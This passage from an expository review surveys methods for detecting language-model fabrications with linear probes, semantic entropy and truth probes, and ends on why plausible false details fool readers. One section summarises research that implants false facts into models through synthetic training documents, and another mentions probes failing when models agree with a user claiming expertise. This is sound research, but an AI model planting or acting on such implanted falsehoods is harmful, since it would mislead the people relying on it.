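2. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both counted as fabricated.
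3. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden state of each token, at a layer 95% of the way through the model.
4. They gave each entity the highest score of any token in it.

The score of a token is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the token's hidden state, w is a list of weights, and w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. Training sets w and the constant b. The formula turns any sum into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. If the three parts of "14 March 1972" scored 0.10, 0.35 and 0.81, the whole date would score 0.81, the highest of the three. Taking the highest score makes sense because a mistake may affect only part of a phrase, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". A later project, *Features as Rewards* (2026), uses one probe to find where an entity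 begins and ends and another to detect whether the model made it up.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers before the probe. Adapters let the model compute hidden states that suit the probe, but they can also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a training penalty for such changes almost eliminated them and reduced accuracy very little.

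The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the recall at a false positive rate of 10%:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers on many topics) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not used in training) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
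| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

The TriviaQA scores are too high because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. Semantic entropy, however, may work better on long answers than these figures show. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed. After "In 1971 Lennon released", several different continuations would be true, so large differences don't always indicate an error.

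Asking the model directly worked worse than either method. When the researchers asked a model whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination, its replies had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68.

### What a recall of 72% means in practice

Imagine that Llama 3.3 70B has written answers with 1,000 entities, of which 100 are fabricated. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe with adapters would sort them like this:

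| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fabricated entities | 72 | 28 |
| 900 correct entities | 90 | 810 |

More than half of the 162 flags are false alarms. An editor who looked up every flagged entity would check 162 instead of 1,000, but would still publish 28 fabrications. A larger share of the flags would be correct if fabrications were more common. With 300 fabricated entities, the same probe would catch about 217 and raise 70 false alarms.

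False alarms do more harm when software acts on them automatically. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know" whenever any token scored above 0.5. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Per 1,000 questions, Llama 3.3 70B went from 212 correct and 549 wrong answers to 96 correct and 95 wrong. The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones, a loss the researchers consider too great for ordinary use.

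### Errors in the labels

These scores measure how well the probes agree with Claude's labels, which contain mistakes. To find out how many, the researchers had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and missed the other 175 because it never picked them out for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a separate check on 50 entities from real answers, a human annotator agreed with Claude 84% of the time.

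If the same rates applied to the imaginary set of 1,000 entities, Claude would label 81 of the real fabrications and 142 correct details as fabricated, so most of the "fabrications" in the test would be true. If the set had 500 real fabrications, Claude would label 403 of them and 79 correct details as fabricated, so the harm to the test depends on how often the model makes things up. In either case, some of the probe's apparent false alarms may be real errors that Claude missed, and some of its apparent successes may be correct details that Claude mislabeled.

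The labels may also be systematically biased against obscure details, because the instructions told Claude to be sceptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not confirm them. A probe could therefore score well partly by flagging obscure details, whether or not they are true. Testing it separately on the entities marked "Not Supported" would show how much this affects its score.

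### When every entity is real

Obeso and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that many errors are relational and contain no invented entity. For example, the claim that Lennon died in Liverpool wrongly connects a real person to a real city.

The labels still cover some of these errors. Claude's instructions required an entity to be correct in the context of its sentence, so Claude could mark "Liverpool" as unsupported. When it could not attribute an error to a single name or date, it sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" or a claim that a named senator's opposition had kept the US Senate from ratifying something. The academy and the senator both exist, but the claims about them may be false. Such phrases were a minority. In one set of answers, half of the marked passages had five tokens or fewer, and nine in ten had 13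 or fewer.

The probes did about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other kinds of entity. These categories don't separate invented names from real names in false claims, so a high average could hide poor results on relational errors or on events that never happened, such as the Liverpool talk.

### Errors that draw on learned associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a reason to expect probes to miss errors of this kind. They argue that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Their example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He lived and worked there for years, so training text often mentions the two together, and a model may use that association in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. If the model says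 Brenda Johnston, a name it has learned nothing about, was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

The example also shows how easily people accept a false link between a person and a place. The paper contrasts the false birthplace with an answer it presents as correct, that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

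To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues used *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from one word to later ones:

1. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words.
2. They blocked attention to the person's name and recorded the probabilities again.
3. They measured the shift between the two sets of probabilities.
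4. They used the average shift for correct answers as a threshold. Wrong answers with a larger shift were *associated* errors, and the rest were *unassociated*.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

shift = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

For each possible word, p is its probability before the block, q is its probability afterwards, and m is the average of the two. Suppose only two words are possible. If the first word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the shift is 0.37. The shift is 0 when the probabilities stay the same, and its maximum is about 0.69.

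The researchers applied this test to 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. (Birthplaces were not included, so the Obama example only illustrates the idea.) Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Each detector then had to separate one kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Basis of the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
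|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state for the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the best of the three probes caught 87% of unassociated errors with a false positive rate of 7.5%, but only 60% of associated errors with a false positive rate of 32%. Comparing five sampled answers gave the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. The model therefore probably repeats many associated errors across samples.

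Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to decline questions it would get wrong and still answer the rest. It declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors declined questions that led to associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it could answer correctly (29.5%).

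### How far the grouping builds in the result

Part of the gap follows from how the researchers defined the groups, as it did with ghost and flickering errors. An associated error, by definition, depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that measured only this dependence would tend to rate associated errors as safer than correct answers. Using the answer's probability as a detector has a related problem, because blocking the name has more effect when the model strongly favoured a particular answer. It is therefore unsurprising that this detector performed close to chance.

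Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping makes some of their results inevitable, and offer other evidence. Disrupting the hidden states for the name or the last word, without blocking attention, again changed correct answers and associated errors far more than unassociated errors. The mix of errors also varied with the person's popularity. Unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers for the least popular people and 34% for the most popular, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14%. These checks support the claim that associated errors resemble correct answers inside the model, but they don't show how large the gap in detection would be without the grouping.

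In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea without sorting errors by the model's internal behaviour. They invented 20,000 people with facts such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and linked surnames to these facts with a set probability to imitate real patterns, such as Russian birthplaces for surnames ending in "-kov". Surnames gave no clue at a probability of 0 and nearly always did at 0.9. The researchers trained small language models on half of the people and tested whether probes and other detectors could recognise wrong answers. Some detectors did well when surnames gave no clue, but their scores fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

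For real models, the researchers measured how often Wikipedia mentions the entities in a question together with those in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

The overlap between two names is the share of articles mentioning either name that mention both. If 1,000 articles mentioned Lennon, 5,000 mentioned Liverpool and 200 mentioned both, the overlap would be 200 / 5,800, or about 3%. Every detector tested on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, two open models from 2025, became less accurate on SimpleQA as overlap rose. For the answers with the highest overlap, most did barely better than guessing.

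This experiment comes closer to testing plausibility than the blocked-attention experiment, because readers may share such associations, as with Masahito Noto and baseball. But no readers were asked to judge the answers, and a particular claim about two entities may not sound believable even if they often appear in the same articles.

Cheang and colleagues' findings are also limited by the models and questions they used. The two models had about 7 and 8 billion parameters and no chat training, and the four types of question each called for a single name or date. The type of question probably matters. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about relations involving invented subjects, such as which instrument a made-up musician plays. The better a simple linear formula could describe the relation inside the model, the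 more often the model made up an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may make up a substantial share of the mistakes people meet in practice, because people often ask about well-known subjects. Their data only moderately support this warning, since unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones even for the most popular people. The balance may shift in larger models, which have learned more facts about such people, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

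### How both results can be true

Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.9, while Cheang and colleagues report 0.69 at best for associated errors. The results are compatible, as the weighted-average formula of Darshan and colleagues shows. In Llama 3 8B, 16% of all errors were associated. A detector that scored 0.69 on these and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

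About 29% of errors about the most popular people were associated errors, and the same detector would still score 0.86 overall. The texts, models and probes differ too much to treat the close match as confirmation, but it shows how a detector can have a high average score while nearly failing on one kind of error.

Obscurity may explain much of the probes' success on unassociated errors. Wikipedia page views alone separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.93, so the hidden states added fairly little. A probe could do well by responding to unfamiliar subjects, like the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Obeso and colleagues did not compare their probes with a measure of popularity, which should be useful on long answers full of minor details.

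If this is right, a probe can catch many fabrications that would fool a reader. Most people have no reason to doubt that someone called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but the model's hidden states are likely to reveal the error. The Obama error is just as believable to someone who doesn't know his birthplace, and much harder for a probe to catch. In the Liverpool talk, the probe seems more likely to flag "14 March" than "Liverpool", because Liverpool is strongly associated with Lennon and the date probably isn't.

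Obeso and colleagues published their labelled answers, so someone could test this directly by separating invented entities from false links between real ones and calculating an AUROC for each.

### Probes on errors they were not trained on

How well a probe works also depends on its training examples. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on every kind of entity at once, and on long answers it scored about 0.10 higher than probes trained only on trivia. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that narrower training can fail completely with academic references.

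Chen and colleagues asked models to list papers on 50 computer science topics and checked each part of each reference. When Qwen2.5-32B had to give 15 references at a time, 40% of its titles and 41% of its years were correct, but only 13% of its author lists and 8% of its complete references. Separate probes for each part (title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifier) had AUROCs ranging from 0.81 for years to 0.92 for authors. When a probe was applied to a different part of the reference, its AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe trained on false titles was almost useless for false years. They conclude that the model represents each kind of error differently. This is compatible with the results of Obeso and colleagues, because a probe trained on all the kinds together can combine several signals.

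Some of these errors must be relational, because a reference can credit a real paper to real researchers who did not write it. The study does not separate relational errors from invented names.

Probes also score lower on question sets they weren't trained on. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary probes learn irrelevant clues, such as the length of an answer, so they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Since each answer appeared with both words, its length could no longer reveal the result. The new probes, trained only on TriviaQA, beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on other question sets. They still reached only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The three models had only 2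 to 3 billion parameters, and on PopQA they often asked for clarification, which counted as an error.

Some high scores in earlier research came from flaws in the test sets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors and found that in four of six popular test sets, the prompt text gave away the answer. On HaluBench, which lacks this flaw, two trained probes still reached 0.91, while the methods that needed no labelled examples did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, which counts departures from a source document as errors, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A probe that can recognise false statements about the world may not help detect whether a summary matches its source.

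### Dates that are nearly right

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, come closest to comparing plausible and absurd dates. They calculated simple statistics from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed ready-made answers, rather than training a probe. One statistic, the attention score, measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

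For questions about the year of a historical event, the researchers moved the correct year by three increasing amounts. Errors closer to the correct year were harder to detect, with the attention score's AUROC falling from 0.75 for the largest errors to 0.70 for the middle ones and 0.61 for the smallest. The score detected replies that answered a completely different question almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the result from the best layer for each test.

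They made small numerical errors much easier to detect by also calculating the statistic for versions of each answer with 1, 2 or 5 added or subtracted, and measuring how far the original stood out from these neighbours. Across a mix of history, multiplication and counting questions, this raised the AUROC of another statistic from 0.56 to 0.96 for the smallest errors. The method works because a correct answer stands out from the wrong ones around it. For the Liverpool talk, 13 and 15 March are as false as 14 March, so no neighbouring date would stand out as correct.

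### False links between familiar names

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent work on relational errors, asks a model which of two real people fits a description. In one example, the model must choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The description is of someone who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers suggest that it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, even though both men recorded for the label.

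ScientistQA contains similar questions about scientists. For some of them, separate questions had confirmed that the model had learned the relevant facts. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a widely used probe | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Best other method based on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
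| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Keyword removal | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The scores for the known facts are close to those Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors, though the two studies chose their errors in completely different ways. False links may not fully explain the lower scores on ScientistQA, because its questions are also more complicated than trivia and always offer two similar candidates.

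Keyword removal, the method that Tong and colleagues propose, tests which words led the model to its answer:

1. It measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer to the other candidate.
2. It neutralises each keyword in turn, by replacing the word's internal representation with an average one, and records how the preference changes.
3. It removes an influential keyword completely and repeats the test on the remaining ones.
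4. A classifier, trained on earlier examples, uses the pattern of changes to judge whether the original answer was wrong.

If "Warner Bros. Records" misled the model, removing it should shift the model's preference to Stewart, because the clue about the All-Stars would have more influence. If the model already preferred Stewart because of the All-Stars, removing that clue should leave it with no clear preference. A classifier trained only on scientists also worked on athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.93.

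Comparing answers with reference material worked as well or better. A separate program that compared both candidate answers with full profiles of the scientists scored 0.93 on the known facts and 0.99 on all questions. When it checked only the chosen answer, its scores fell to 0.72 and 0.81. Having a second candidate therefore helps a great deal, and may also explain part of the success of keyword removal.

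An ordinary answer doesn't come with a second candidate, so for two other test sets, Tong and colleagues had a language model supply one. This is feasible when the question has a correct answer. Removing a misleading keyword cannot lead the model to the right date for the Liverpool talk, because no right date exists.

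## Do truth probes respond to falsehood or to implausibility?

Most of the probes described so far learned from models' own answers, in which the wrong details are often also obscure. A *truth probe* instead learns from short statements that researchers write or select. This gives researchers more control over the examples, but the probe may still learn plausibility instead of truth, because simple true statements usually sound more likely than simple false ones. A probe that detected only implausibility could therefore score well, but it would label the Liverpool talk as true because the talk sounds plausible.

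### How a truth probe works

Much of the later work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Their statements cover simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means in English. A model reads each statement, and the researchers record its hidden state at the last token. The simplest probe then needs only two averages:

truth direction = average hidden state of true statements − average hidden state of false statements

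The probe scores a statement by multiplying each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the truth direction and adding the results. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), the truth direction is the difference, (2, 0). A new statement at (2.8, 4) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 4 = 5.6, close to the 6 of an average true statement. One at (1.2, 4) scores 2.4, close to the 2 of an average false statement. The second number doesn't affect the score because it has the same average in true and false statements.

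Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers also worked on the Spanish translations, so they had learned more than the facts of one subject. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large models represent truth linearly, meaning that a direction in the models' activations separates true statements from false ones.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to show one way that learning to predict words could produce a truth direction. In the training data, true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so separating the two helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false only much later. If large models learn in the same order, the truth direction depends on facts they have already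 memorised. A model that hasn't memorised where Lennon was in March 1972 would have little to compare the Liverpool talk with.

### Separating truth from likelihood

A fair test needs statements whose truth and likelihood point in opposite directions:

| | Sounds likely | Sounds unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| True | Lennon moved to New York in 1971 | Lennon returned his MBE medal to the Queen |
| False | Lennon spoke at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1972 | Lennon died in the Mona Lisa |

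A truth probe and a likelihood detector will both pass a test that compares only the move to New York with the Mona Lisa death. But on statements like the MBE and the Liverpool talk, a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 1.0 and a perfect likelihood detector an AUROC of 0.

Marks and Tegmark checked whether likelihood explained their results and concluded that it did not. One useful control is a negated statement such as "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the two names often appear together.

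Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used a stronger control. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. This made the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. In a separate test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the correct one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs for some of the probes were:

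| Training examples for the probe | Wrong answer more likely | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play in which a character is honest or deceives someone | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 |

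Probes trained on plain statements of fact passed the likelihood test almost perfectly, so they do not simply measure how likely the model is to write an answer. But they nearly always scored the wrong answer higher when it followed the instruction. The researchers built the probe in the last row themselves, and they say its perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed its training examples to separate truth from both likelihood and instruction-following.

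*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that a probe cannot learn whether to respond to truth or to the prescribed answer if every answer in its training examples follows the instructions. The probe may then fail even though another linear probe could recover the truth from the same hidden states.

The likelihood test does not settle the question about plausible fabrications, because the scoring rule made wrong answers likely in that context without making them more believable as claims about the world. The model had presumably also learned the right answers.

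*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests how plausibility affects probes for grammar rather than truth. Probes trained on plausible examples to recognise grammatical sentences were, on average, only 1.06 percentage points less accurate on implausible ones. An equivalent test for truth would need many true statements that sound absurd, which are much harder to find than grammatical sentences that sound absurd.

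### False facts taught to a model

The most direct evidence comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, who trained models to accept false facts and then examined the models with truth probes. They divided the facts into four grades:

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | nothing the model has read |
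| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science |

The training had four steps:

1. For each false fact, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true.
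2. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revised them.
3. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web texts, which made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict this mixture, with one false fact per copy of the model.

The researchers trained the probe on 200 true and false statements based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each statement described something, such as a Colombian airline, and assigned it to a right or wrong category, such as "company" or "plant". For each implanted fact, they applied the probe to 40 questions that each had a true answer and an implanted one. They counted how often the probe rated the implanted answer true and the original answer false. It did so often for most of the facts,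 but not for the most egregious ones.

This probe's training data included no implanted falsehoods. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Including implanted true facts kept the probe from classifying everything recently taught to the model as false.

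The stricter probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events but still none about later ones. The most plausible falsehoods were therefore the hardest to distinguish from truths, even for a probe trained to find them.

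### Plausible to the model, or accepted by it?

These results are consistent with truth probes responding to implausibility. But it may also be that the training worked better for plausible facts, in which case the probe correctly detected which claims the model now treated as true.

The models' behaviour supports this second explanation. When challenged, they generally kept the more plausible implanted claims and gave up the egregious ones more easily. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, on most measures. Acceptance therefore rose with plausibility, so a probe's score alone cannot show which of the two the probe is detecting.

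There is also some evidence that the stricter probe responded to implausibility. When Slocum and colleagues broke its direction down into recognisable features, several concerned falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and wrong geography. Others concerned whether something was normal or conventional, and these raised a statement's truth score. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect the probe relied on this. It may have caught some of the less plausible implanted claims because of the tone of the documents used to train the model on them.

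A truth score can also change without any training. Instructions written to convince the model of a false fact affected the first probe much as the synthetic documents did. But models given only instructions often abandoned the claim under pressure.

The grades reflect how hard a fact is to implant, so they only approximate how plausible readers would find it. One fact graded "egregious" is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450 °F for cakes, which someone who never bakes might believe. The list of false facts also includes the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened. This may be a mistake, but with so few facts per grade, even one wrong label would matter.

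The experiment's main limit is that researchers had to teach the models these falsehoods. Each one had about 20 million tokens of supporting text, and models typically began to accept the false facts after 1 to 5 million. A spontaneous fabrication like the Liverpool talk has no such supporting text, so the experiment is a better model of a misconception that is widespread in the training data than of a detail that a model makes up to fill a gap.

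One result concerns falsehoods the model had not been taught. The researchers chose surprising real events from after the end of the model's training data, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and used as the false version a world in which those events had not happened. Even before any further training, the original model's answers often fit the false version because it was more predictable. A fair test needs this contrast between likely falsehoods and unlikely truths, but this result is about the model's answers rather than a probe's scores.

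### Statements about things that do not exist

Some statements are neither true nor false about the real world because their subjects do not exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses three labels: true, false and neither. A probe with only two labels has to label a claim about the nonexistent Wexcombe Institute true or false, and might label it false just because the name is unfamiliar.

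In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of "neither" statement. *Fictional* statements use names from well-known stories, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. *Synthetic* statements use invented names, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The invented names imitate the letter-pair frequencies of real or fictional names, and a filter removes any that resemble existing words. A fictional statement and a synthetic one can therefore be spelled similarly but differ in familiarity.

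Dies and colleagues measured familiarity by the average probability that models assigned to the last name or term in each statement. True statements were the most familiar by this measure, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. Truth and familiarity were therefore correlated even in a carefully designed set of statements.

The researchers then tested how easily 21 models could be made to reject true statements they had previously accepted. Before each question, they showed the model 100 statements of one kind and asked whether a new statement was true, false or neither. The measure was

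retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted / true statements accepted before

The median rates across models were:

| Statements shown first | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from real names | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

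Unfamiliar names disturbed the models' judgements much more than familiar fictional ones. Some of this effect may be imitation. A model that has just read 100 statements about non-existent places may start to answer "neither" to everything, and "neither" counted as a retraction.

Dies and colleagues ran an equivalent test on probes by relabelling synthetic or fictional statements as true and retraining the probe. Median retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for word definitions. Synthetic statements often had at least as much effect as fictional ones, but this varied by subject. A probe's classifications therefore seem much more stable than a model's answers. But all these rates concern true statements, so they do not show whether a probe would classify a false statement with familiar names as true.

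A high truth score can also hide a weakly supported claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that accepts that Oslo is in Norway but has not ruled out that it is in Sweden. It may give this claim the same score as "Paris is in France", although the claim about Oslo is more fragile. To measure the difference, they combine a claim with each of the other statements that the model does not reject, in the form "Given [other statement], [claim]", and apply a probe to the result:

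stability = combinations in which the claim still passes as true / all combinations

If a claim about Lennon still passed in 88 of 100 combinations, its stability would be 0.88. Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for claims about cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical statements. A claim's own score explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 30 of 36 pairings of model and subject, less stable claims moved more than others with similar scores when someone repeatedly challenged the model. This method might expose a fabrication that scores well on its own, but the study does not compare true claims with false ones that the model accepts.

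### Evidence that the direction is partly about truth

If truth probes detected only implausibility, they should fail on falsehoods written to sound plausible. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements covering five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. For four of the five, a language model wrote about 600 true statements and 600 false ones, and was instructed to make the false ones sound plausible. For Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind of truth also worked well on the other four.

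This is good evidence against the simplest version of the implausibility theory. But the facts tested are mostly well known, such as the number of sides on a triangle or the boiling point of water. Even a plausible false version of such a fact contradicts something the model has learned. The results for fiction also suggest that "truth" here partly means agreement with familiar texts, since the claim that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor counts as true.

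The same probes performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when models changed their answers to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did about as poorly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that false statements met the user's expectations. Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar weakness when wrong answers followed an instruction.

A probe trained on all these situations together worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some directions that separate true from false in almost every subject, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe that fails on plausible fabrications might therefore have learned the wrong mixture of directions. Better training examples could improve it, but not if the model has learned nothing about the claim.

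Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They trained models to play historical figures and tested claims that people believed at the time but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. In the role-playing version of Llama 3.3 70B, these old beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are still true. The role-play training accounted for only 0.05 of the old beliefs' score.

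Outdated beliefs scored well above ordinary falsehoods, but false claims on the same topics that the historical figures would have rejected scored about as high. The subject matter or the format, rather than plausibility, may therefore explain much of the higher score. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate what the figures would have believed from what they would have rejected. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This suggests that the truth probe detects something other than what people in the past would have believed, but the comparison does not cover what modern readers find believable.

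### What a low falsehood score means

The evidence is consistent with truth probes responding to conflict between a statement and what the model has learned. An absurd falsehood usually conflicts with much of that knowledge, while a plausible one may conflict with only a single fact. If the model never learned that fact, the probe has nothing to detect. This would also explain why Cheang and colleagues found it so hard to separate errors based on learned associations from correct answers.

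A probe may therefore give a plausible statement a low falsehood score because the statement is true, because the model learned the same mistake from its training text, or because the model learned nothing that contradicts the claim. The probe may also be responding to something other than truth, such as whether the statement follows an instruction.

How reassuring a low falsehood score is depends on which kinds of falsehood are likely. Suppose half of a set of statements are false, and a probe gives low scores to 95% of the true ones. If it also gives low scores to 5% of the false ones, as it might when they are absurd, a statement with a low score has a 95% chance of being true. If it gives low scores to 60% of the false ones because they are plausible, that chance falls to 61%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a probe's record on simple falsehoods is weak evidence of its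 reliability on plausible ones.

A high falsehood score is usually more informative than a low one because it suggests that the statement conflicts with something the model has learned. But a true statement can also score high if it is surprising or obscure.

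## Why do details make a false account more believable?

A truth probe seems to respond when a statement conflicts with what a model has learned, and readers similarly compare statements with what they remember. A plausible fabrication may conflict only with a fact that the reader never learned or doesn't think of, and well-chosen details can make it even more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments that used text written by people, not AI answers.

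### The reader's first check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, distinguish two ways in which people guard against misinformation. They judge whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the content itself is believable. Some content, such as a contradiction or the spoken sentence "I am mute", fails whatever its source. People have to compare most other claims with their existing beliefs, but nobody can search through everything they know each time.

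Sperber and colleagues propose that people get a cheap, imperfect check as a by-product of understanding:

1. To make sense of a sentence, a listener automatically recalls a little related knowledge.
2. The listener combines this knowledge with the new claim and draws conclusions.
3. If the result is a contradiction, the listener starts to assess the claim more closely.

To understand the claim that Lennon died in the Mona Lisa, a reader has to recall that the Mona Lisa is a painting, which exposes the error. The claim about the Liverpool talk brings to mind the Beatles, their home city and the fact that universities invite famous speakers, all of which fit it. Readers can understand this claim without recalling that Lennon moved to New York, so even those who once learned of the move may not think of it, and they have no reason to search their memory if they haven't noticed a contradiction.

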